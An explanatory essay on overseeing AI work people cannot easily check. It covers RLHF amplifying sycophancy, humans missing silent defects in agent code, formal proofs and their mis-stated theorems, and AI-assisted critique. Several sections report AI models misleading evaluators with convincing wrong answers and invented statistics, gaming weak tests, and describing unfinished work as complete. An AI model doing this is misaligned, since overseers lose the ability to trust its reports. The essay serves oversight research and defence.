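Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is about models that agree with a user's false belief. They take an idealised version of RLHF, in which training raises the reward as far as it can while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. The solution is

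new probability of an answer = old probability × *e*^(*βr*) ÷ *Z*,

where *r* is the reward for that answer, *β* measures how hard training pushes, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows with its reward. It follows that a fault becomes more common exactly when answers with the fault have a higher average weight than answers without it. If the original model almost never shows the fault, there is little to multiply. The proof works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks, so it also covers errors that judges miss.

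Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 20% are wrong but convincing, and 30% are obviously wrong, and judges approve everything except the obvious errors. In the middle column below, training gives every approved answer ten times the weight of a rejected one. In the last column, judges prefer the convincing wrong answers to the correct ones, perhaps because a correct answer has to include some uncertainty, and training gives the convincing wrong answers twenty times the weight of a rejected one.

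| | Before training | Convincing errors rewarded as much as correct answers | Convincing errors rewarded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 68% | 54% |
| Convincingly wrong | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| Approved by judges | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| Missed-error rate | 40% | 87% | 93% |

In the middle column, training produces more correct answers, but nearly all the remaining errors are ones the judges can't see. In the last column, correctness hardly improves, yet the approval rate is almost identical. An overseer who sees only approvals can't tell whether the model got better or just more convincing.

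Real training only approximates this formula. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration the researchers tried.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of RLHF on human judges. They compared models before and after RLHF on two kinds of task with known answers.

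For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, as Bowman and colleagues did, and cut each question to two options. The model chose one and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through a freelancing site, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. For the programming task, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Each task used 250 randomly chosen questions. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were looking at.

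Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward based on general user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The other used a reward based on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of reading question. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

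| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Missed-error rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The missed-error rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates cover the same questions.

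Out of 100 wrong answers in the first column, evaluators flag 53 before RLHF and 30 afterwards. There are still 100 errors, and evaluators now miss 70 of them, but somebody counting flags would think the number of errors had fallen by more than 40%.

The evaluators' comments help explain how. Before RLHF, the model might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, an error that even a reader who knew nothing about the subject could notice. After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model trained with RLHF produced wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3%, but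 it failed the first test the evaluator tried. The code also became harder to read after RLHF, which led evaluators to rely more on tests.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions for both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds rather than 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained with the true answers as the reward, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, so the original reward caused the problem. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's errors.

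This experiment is old for the field, and its models, with about 7 billion parameters, were far less capable than today's. More importantly, the judges could have judged the work correctly, but it was slow to check and they were short of time. The study therefore bears only by inference on work that people cannot check at all. The same effect could arise there, because the reward depends on what judges approve, regardless of why they miss the rest.

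### Silent defects and visible failures

Later studies moved from single answers to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and hand back finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

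Participants readily dealt with the visible failures. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should come to zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not. But people only try the refund test if it occurs to them that refunds might be the problem.

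Dissanayake and colleagues traced where people went wrong across all 71 tasks. Participants rarely skipped checking, and in 65 tasks they did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 the checking stayed generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 the participant looked at a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They overlooked what the evidence meant in five cases and recognised the defect in 30, and they fixed 26 of those. Two more defects were fixed by other routes. Most failures happened before the participant had any revealing evidence, because people didn't know what to test.

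Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, perhaps partly because fixing takes time. Success rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

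### Approving a reasonable process

A natural remedy is to show the overseer how the agent reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for the user and shows its steps with screenshots.

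In the first study, people used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth ticket price after failing to find it. Only three of the people noticed. Participants also complained that the record of steps was long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

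The second study therefore tested three shorter displays of work that the agent had already finished. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that cited screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only a rough guide. When participants approved a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done the same.

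This mistake is understandable because people have expectations about a process even when they have none about the answer. Looking up ticket prices and multiplying them by four visits is a sensible plan even if the agent invents one of the prices, and the overseer can check only the plan.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the original, using new participants and runs of the agent with GPT-5. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't reduce missed errors. When participants spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. But when they approved a wrong answer, their average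 confidence in that verdict was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a tick. The study had only 12 participants, so the true effect on confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes, but they could open a browser and redo the task, and many did, so this was again work that was slow to check.

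### Overselling on work that is hard to check

In the experiments with seeded defects or finished runs, researchers chose which errors people saw. In everyday use, an overseer often first reads the model's description of its work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In this account, the models often described unfinished work as finished and played down problems. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making that clear. This happened mostly on large tasks and on those that a program couldn't easily check.

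For example, when asked to reproduce a published experiment and extend it, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where a failure would have been obvious. The reports contained long lists of things done, sometimes with tick marks, and any limitations section understated how serious the gaps were. But if the researcher asked directly whether the model had completed all the instructions, it usually answered at once that it had not. Asking takes little effort, but it only helps with missing work, not with work the model did badly.

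The suspected cause is the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula. If the people or programs that grade hard tasks during training can't see the gaps in the work, a report that hides them scores as high as honest, complete work, and higher than a report that admits them. This explanation is a guess, and the account rests mainly on one person's use of two models since replaced by newer ones. The researcher also gave them unusually difficult tasks with little supervision, which probably made the problems more common.

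In its post, Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. It also predicted that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. If that is right, overseers will see the models become more honest on tasks they can check, and may wrongly assume the models have also become more honest on the rest.

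### Whether overseers lose their skills

An overseer's expectations come from knowledge, and knowledge fades without practice. Bainbridge raised this worry about plant operators, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that supervising weakens the abilities it requires, because people who hand over the work have fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task. The studies they cite report weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and loss of skill among people who rely on automation.

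Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop with training. A tired overseer approves plans that are short, confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, later models will produce more such plans, which overseers will scrutinize even less. There is some evidence for each step, but they present the full loop as a risk, not as something anyone has observed.

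Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on skill loss is weaker than their conclusion. They wrote a position paper, and some of the studies it cites are only loosely related to oversight. One found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether those people would miss more errors. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds.

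Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much experience people had with AI agents and how many silent defects they fixed, though one interviewee said their coding skills were "getting rusty". This comparison can't show whether using agents erodes skill, because heavy users may have started out more skilled. A better test would follow the same people for months and measure how well they find errors without help.

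### When non-experts do catch errors

The same experiments show that people without specialist training judge better under some conditions. One condition is that they already know something relevant. In the first conversation of Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, the assistant had no track record. When it disagreed with students on questions they had felt very sure about, 84% switched if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% if it was arguing for the wrong one, so they could partly tell good arguments from bad. On questions where they had been unsure, they were no more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

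Clumsy errors are also easier to catch. Before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught more than half of the wrong answers in both reading setups and about 70% of the wrong programs, even with short time limits. These errors contradicted themselves or failed the first simple test.

People also improve once they learn they have missed something. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of this gain. A visible failure seemed to have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only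 six people, so the drop may be exaggerated.

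## Finding a check outside the overseer: proofs, experiments and outcomes

An overseer who can't judge a piece of work reliably can ask for it in a form that something else can test. A computer can check a formal proof, a laboratory can test a design, and events can show whether a forecast was right. The results don't depend on how convincing the work looks.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which works badly when the proof is very long. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, according to *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026), an essay on answers that nobody can judge.

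Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. The project took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). AI systems can now translate proofs into this form in days or weeks, most often in a language called Lean.

The part of Lean that does the checking is called the kernel. It starts from a few axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and a fixed set of rules. A university course, *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, uses the theorem 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and the idea of a next number, and two rules define addition:

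*n* + 0 = *n*

*n* + (the number after *m*) = the number after (*n* + *m*)

Using the second rule twice and then the first turns 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is how Lean defines 4. The kernel does a calculation like this and accepts the theorem because both sides come out the same. It rejects a long proof if any step doesn't follow. An author can temporarily fill a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, including the gap.

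The kernel doesn't need to be as capable as the proof's author. Pesce points out that a proof checker runs the same few thousand lines of code on every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. People can also use a proof checker to verify a proof they don't fully understand. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team did this with a proof by Peter Scholze, who had "some small lingering doubts" about it. The team found only minor errors.

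The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. It got past both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of a second checker that someone else had written. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the two programs had unrelated bugs and the false proof used both. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug in Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which can recheck Lean's whole mathematics library, Mathlib, in about 100 seconds.

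### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that customers can never withdraw more than they have deposited, and gets this back:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (deposits withdrawals : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ deposits - withdrawals := Nat.zero_le _
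```

The symbol ℕ means that both amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line states that deposits minus withdrawals is at least zero, and everything after := is the proof. Lean accepts the proof. But because there are no negative natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in ℕ. The theorem is therefore true even of a customer who deposits $3 and withdraws $5, and it has nothing to do with how the bank's software behaves. If the bank changed ℕ to ℤ, which includes negative numbers, the statement would be false and nobody could prove it.

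A Xena Project blog post on interpreting such proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. One version in Lean looks right at first glance but doesn't exclude zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice the Fermat mistake when every attempt at a proof failed, but they wouldn't notice the bank's mistake this way, because its statement is true and easy to prove. So the kernel gives some protection against statements that are too strong, but no warning when a statement is too weak.

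Mismatches like this do happen. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI system. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena Project. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

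Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar check of the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The site is small and audited itself, so the rate may not be typical.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the meaning of the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written version. This is a good reason not to treat a written argument as verified just because it comes with a Lean file. The Lean proof still establishes its own formal statement, so someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can concentrate on that statement.

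Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. An expert may still be able to read one short statement and see that it is right.

An overseer can reduce the risk by writing the formal statement, or having a trusted expert write it, and asking the AI system only for the proof. Comparator, a tool available from Lean's package site, supports this arrangement. It takes the statement in one file, the solution in another and a list of permitted axioms, so the AI system can't quietly swap in an easier theorem or assume the conclusion.

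### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. An earlier version, from 1993, contained an error that Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help to repair, as Bailey (2026) notes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a complete formal proof that its model Claude had written in 11 days. The formal proof had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

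Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of the proof, so Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, checked it by running it. His own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. Even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, he wrote in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). He also ran Comparator, and the proof passed. The statement of the theorem fits on one line, so anyone who knows Lean can check that it is correct in about a minute. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the human proof was right, so for him the main news was how quickly an AI system could formalise it.

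The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Simple groups can't be broken down any further, and the classification is a complete list of the finite ones. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formal proof of 43.1 million lines.

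The work exposed errors in the published arguments, and in this case the checker was more reliable than the human record that the agents were translating. Most of the errors were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The largest concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The project team reached the result a different way, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

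The formal statement is much harder to confirm than Fermat's because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right.

That is evidence, but it can expose only one kind of error. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described something else, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if a definition were loose enough to include extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

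Mathematicians will probably have to rely on formal statements more often. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper.

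### What experts had to judge in the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed it. They reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that it was hard to establish whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced.

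The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, just as proving that an animal has fur and four legs doesn't prove that it is a cat, even if it is one. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that proof checkers don't test for.

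This took weeks. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the proof came out on 10 November with a part still missing. On 25 November, the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it, because it didn't think it should decide alone how long to withhold results.

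A formal proof therefore replaces a very long check with a shorter one, but the overseer may still be unable to do the shorter one. Someone with no training in physics could have compiled the Yang–Mills proof but would not have noticed that the first theorem was too weak.

Most delegated work also concerns the physical world, where a proof is reliable only if its assumptions are true. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes if the steel has a certain strength, but someone still has to test whether the steel is that strong.

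### Testing designs in a laboratory

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, and drug developers often want one that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Even an expert can't reliably tell from the sequence of molecules in a new protein whether it will stick to the target. But a laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it does, usually within days or weeks.

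Suppose that an AI system designs proteins and 11% of its designs bind to their targets. Someone who had to accept a single design on trust would be wrong 89% of the time. A laboratory test makes the same designs useful by identifying the ones that bind. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of *n* designs binds is 1 − 0.89^*n*, which passes 95% at 26 designs. The number needed could be higher in practice, because designs for the same target may all fail for the same reason.

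The test makes errors too, and they matter more when good designs are rare. Suppose it detects 95% of the proteins that bind but also passes 2% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 designs of which 110 bind, it passes about 104 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 15% of the designs that pass are bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 bind, it passes about 9 or 10 good ones and 20 bad ones, so two thirds of those that pass are bad. A laboratory would normally retest the designs that passed, preferably with a different method.

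A binding test also shows only whether the protein binds under laboratory conditions. People still have to decide whether the target was worth binding. The protein might stick to healthy tissue too, or break down before it reaches the target, and finding out takes animal studies and human trials that can last years.

### Scoring forecasts against what happened

Some work can be checked against later events, without an experiment. A hurricane forecast gives the storm's expected position at times such as 24, 72 and 120 hours ahead. Once the storm has passed, forecasters measure the distance between each predicted position and the actual one, and average those distances over many forecasts. This method works just as well for an AI model whose calculations no person could follow by hand.

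The same scores can show whether an AI model forecasts better than human experts. The comparison is fair if both forecast the same storms and committed to their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. But a comparison over part of one season would cover only a few storms. If a model is wrong about the winds steering a storm, its next several forecasts for that storm will probably be off in the same direction, so 40 forecasts of two storms are much weaker evidence than one forecast for each of 40 storms. Officials must also still decide whom to evacuate, because the scores don't settle that.

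### When outcomes are late, rare, irreversible or affected by the decision

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to check against outcomes. The result is known within days, new storms come every year, and the forecast doesn't affect the storm's path. Other tasks can lack any of these advantages.

If outcomes arrive late, the score may apply to a system that nobody uses any more. Developers replace AI models every few months, so a five-year record of investment advice would mostly cover retired models.

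If the event is rare, a good forecaster and a bad one can have the same record for years. Suppose an AI system estimates a dam's yearly chance of failure at 1% when it is really 5%. The dam has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without failing, compared with 90% if the system were right. Ten years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the system is right. By the audit formula for a sample with no errors, ruling out a 5% failure rate would take 59 such years, or 59 similar dams watched for one year.

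Some outcomes are irreversible, so an overseer can't safely wait for them to check an answer. Pesce retells Herodotus's story of Croesus, king of Lydia, who tested seven oracles by asking what he was doing on a certain day. Delphi answered correctly that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb. Croesus then asked whether to attack Persia, and the oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire if he crossed the river Halys. He crossed it, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The prophecy was accurate, but Croesus found out what it meant too late to use it.

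The decision can also hide or change the outcome. Suppose a bank has an AI system assess 1,000 loan applicants and rejects the 200 that the system rates as risky. If 40 of the other 800 fail to repay, the bank knows that the system was wrong about 5% of the people it approved. The bank learns nothing about the 200, who might all have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a random 20 of them. If all 20 repaid, it could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 14% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The bank would lose money on this test if the system was right, and in other settings a random test would be unethical, such as when it means withholding a treatment that a patient clearly needs.

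Medical warnings have a related problem. If an AI system warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, and doctors treat the patient in time, the warning looks like a false alarm. Without comparable patients whom doctors treated differently, the record can't show whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked.

### Asking for a check along with the answer

An overseer can often make work easier to test by changing the request. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) recommends adding "give me a way of verifying that the answer is correct" to a question. For a tax return, that could be a list of the tax authority's rules and how the return satisfies each one. It could also be a way to confirm every citation in a legal memo, or a comparison of a hospital's infection-control plan with the official protocols.

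The layperson with five prescriptions could ask the chatbot for a table of all ten pairs of drugs, with the relevant entry in a published interaction database for each, and then look up the entries themselves. If the chatbot has described a dangerous pair as safe, they can see, without knowing any pharmacology, that its answer doesn't match the database. This method won't catch a danger that the database omits or that arises only when three of the drugs are combined. A pharmacist might catch it, so it still makes sense to ask one.

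The check has to rely on something outside the answer. If the chatbot returns ten rows that all read "checked, safe", it has only repeated its answer as a table. A list of citations is no better if the overseer never opens them.

### Tests that share the answer's mistakes

Programmers often ask an AI system to write both a program and its tests. Cunningham lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether it meets its specification as hard. The difference matters most when the system has misunderstood the task, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both the program and the tests.

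As a simple example, suppose an AI system writes a program to identify leap years and assumes that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The real calendar makes an exception for years divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400. The system then uses its own rule to work out the expected results for the tests.

| Year | Program's answer | Answer the system's test expects | Correct answer |
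|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not a leap year | Not a leap year | Not a leap year |
| 2024 | Leap year | Leap year | Leap year |
| 2000 | Leap year | Leap year | Leap year |
| 1900 | Leap year | Leap year | Not a leap year |

All four tests pass, including the one for 1900, which the program gets wrong. More tests from the same system would pass too. If a programmer later corrected the program, the 1900 test would fail, and an AI system told to make every test pass might put the mistake back.

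Programmers sometimes check their tests by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. If they changed this program to answer "not a leap year" every time, the 2024 test would fail, so the tests do detect some errors. But this exercise can't reveal the mistake about 1900, because the test's expected answer is wrong, whereas a calendar printed in 1900 would reveal it.

Tests are safer when their expected answers come from a source independent of the program, such as past cases with known results or a person who works from the original requirements without seeing the program. A second program is a useful check only if its author didn't copy the first. When Lean's kernel turned out to have a bug in July 2026, the checker lean4lean had the same one, because that part of its code was ported from Lean's.

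## Using AI assistance to judge AI work

A business plan or a statistical report rarely comes with a formal proof, and its outcome may be known too late to help in judging it. The overseer can still ask another AI system, or another copy of the one that produced the work, for assistance. This assistance is useful only if it replaces a judgement the overseer can't make with one they can.

Researchers have mainly studied three kinds of assistance. In critique, a model points out flaws for a person to confirm. In decomposition, a model splits the question into smaller ones. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

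Suppose the manager of a tutoring charity, who has no training in statistics, asks an AI system whether the charity's programme raises test scores. Ten schools received tutors and ten did not, and 50 pupils in each school took the same test. Scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, and the tutored pupils scored 4 points higher on average. The AI system treats the pupils as 1,000 independent results and reports that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 600 times.

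That conclusion is wrong. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so 50 pupils from one school are weaker evidence than 50 pupils from 50 schools. Statisticians correct for this as follows:

corrected margin of error = uncorrected margin × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of pupils per school, and *ρ* measures how alike pupils at the same school are, from 0 (no more alike than any other pupils) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.15, the margin of error almost triples, and chance would produce a 4-point gap more than a quarter of the time. The manager doesn't know this and can't learn it by rereading the report.

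### Critique

Critique relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. In the example, a critic might note that the charity assigned tutors to whole schools, but pupils are counted separately in the report. The manager would not have thought of this, but can understand it and ask to see the 20 school averages. These would range over roughly 30 points, so a gap of 4 would look unremarkable.

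Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out errors in summaries of stories and articles. One critique pointed out that a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them. Readers with critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading. But these readers could check each critique against the original text, so this was work that people could check, though slowly.

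In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested a critic model on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes per program. The model caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. For errors that ChatGPT itself had made, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

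One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with that text. The critic objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir".

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also included fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic's own.

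McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs partly because they worried raters would struggle to tell whether an obscure criticism was right. Raters who were shown a description of the inserted bug agreed with each other more often, but a real overseer has no such description. Suppose the critic also tells the charity manager to use a logarithmic scale because the scores are skewed. That advice sounds as technical as the point about schools but makes almost no difference here, and the manager would need to know some statistics to see which criticism matters.

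The critic may also miss the point about schools. The manager would then see only small corrections and might reasonably conclude that the rest of the report was sound. Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. More encouragingly, although larger models' answers were harder to criticise, their critiques improved enough to keep up.

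Experts share some of the manager's difficulties. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its ratings, experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The experts revised their own ratings about as often when the system was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

Critiques can also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who worked without the critique, had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Someone who saw only the ratings made with the critique might mistake its influence for a consensus.

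The closest real counterpart to the charity's report is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist wrote that an AI reviewer had found a major issue that every human reviewer missed. Another thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that human reviewers raised points that come only from years of experience. These scientists could confirm a technical criticism because they knew the field.

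### Decomposition

Decomposition requires the overseer to be able to check each part, and the parts to add up to the whole. For the charity's report, a model might suggest these questions:

- Do the figures in the report match the spreadsheet?
- Did the charity assign tutors to individual pupils or to whole schools?
- Does the report's calculation assume that pupils' results are independent?

The manager can answer the first question from the spreadsheet, the second from memory, and the third by looking up the name of the statistical test. The last two answers together reveal the flaw. But if the list leaves out the question about schools, the manager can answer everything else correctly and still accept the report. Only someone who knows statistics can tell whether the list is complete.

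Small chances of error also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten parts and the overseer has an independent 95% chance of judging each part correctly, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

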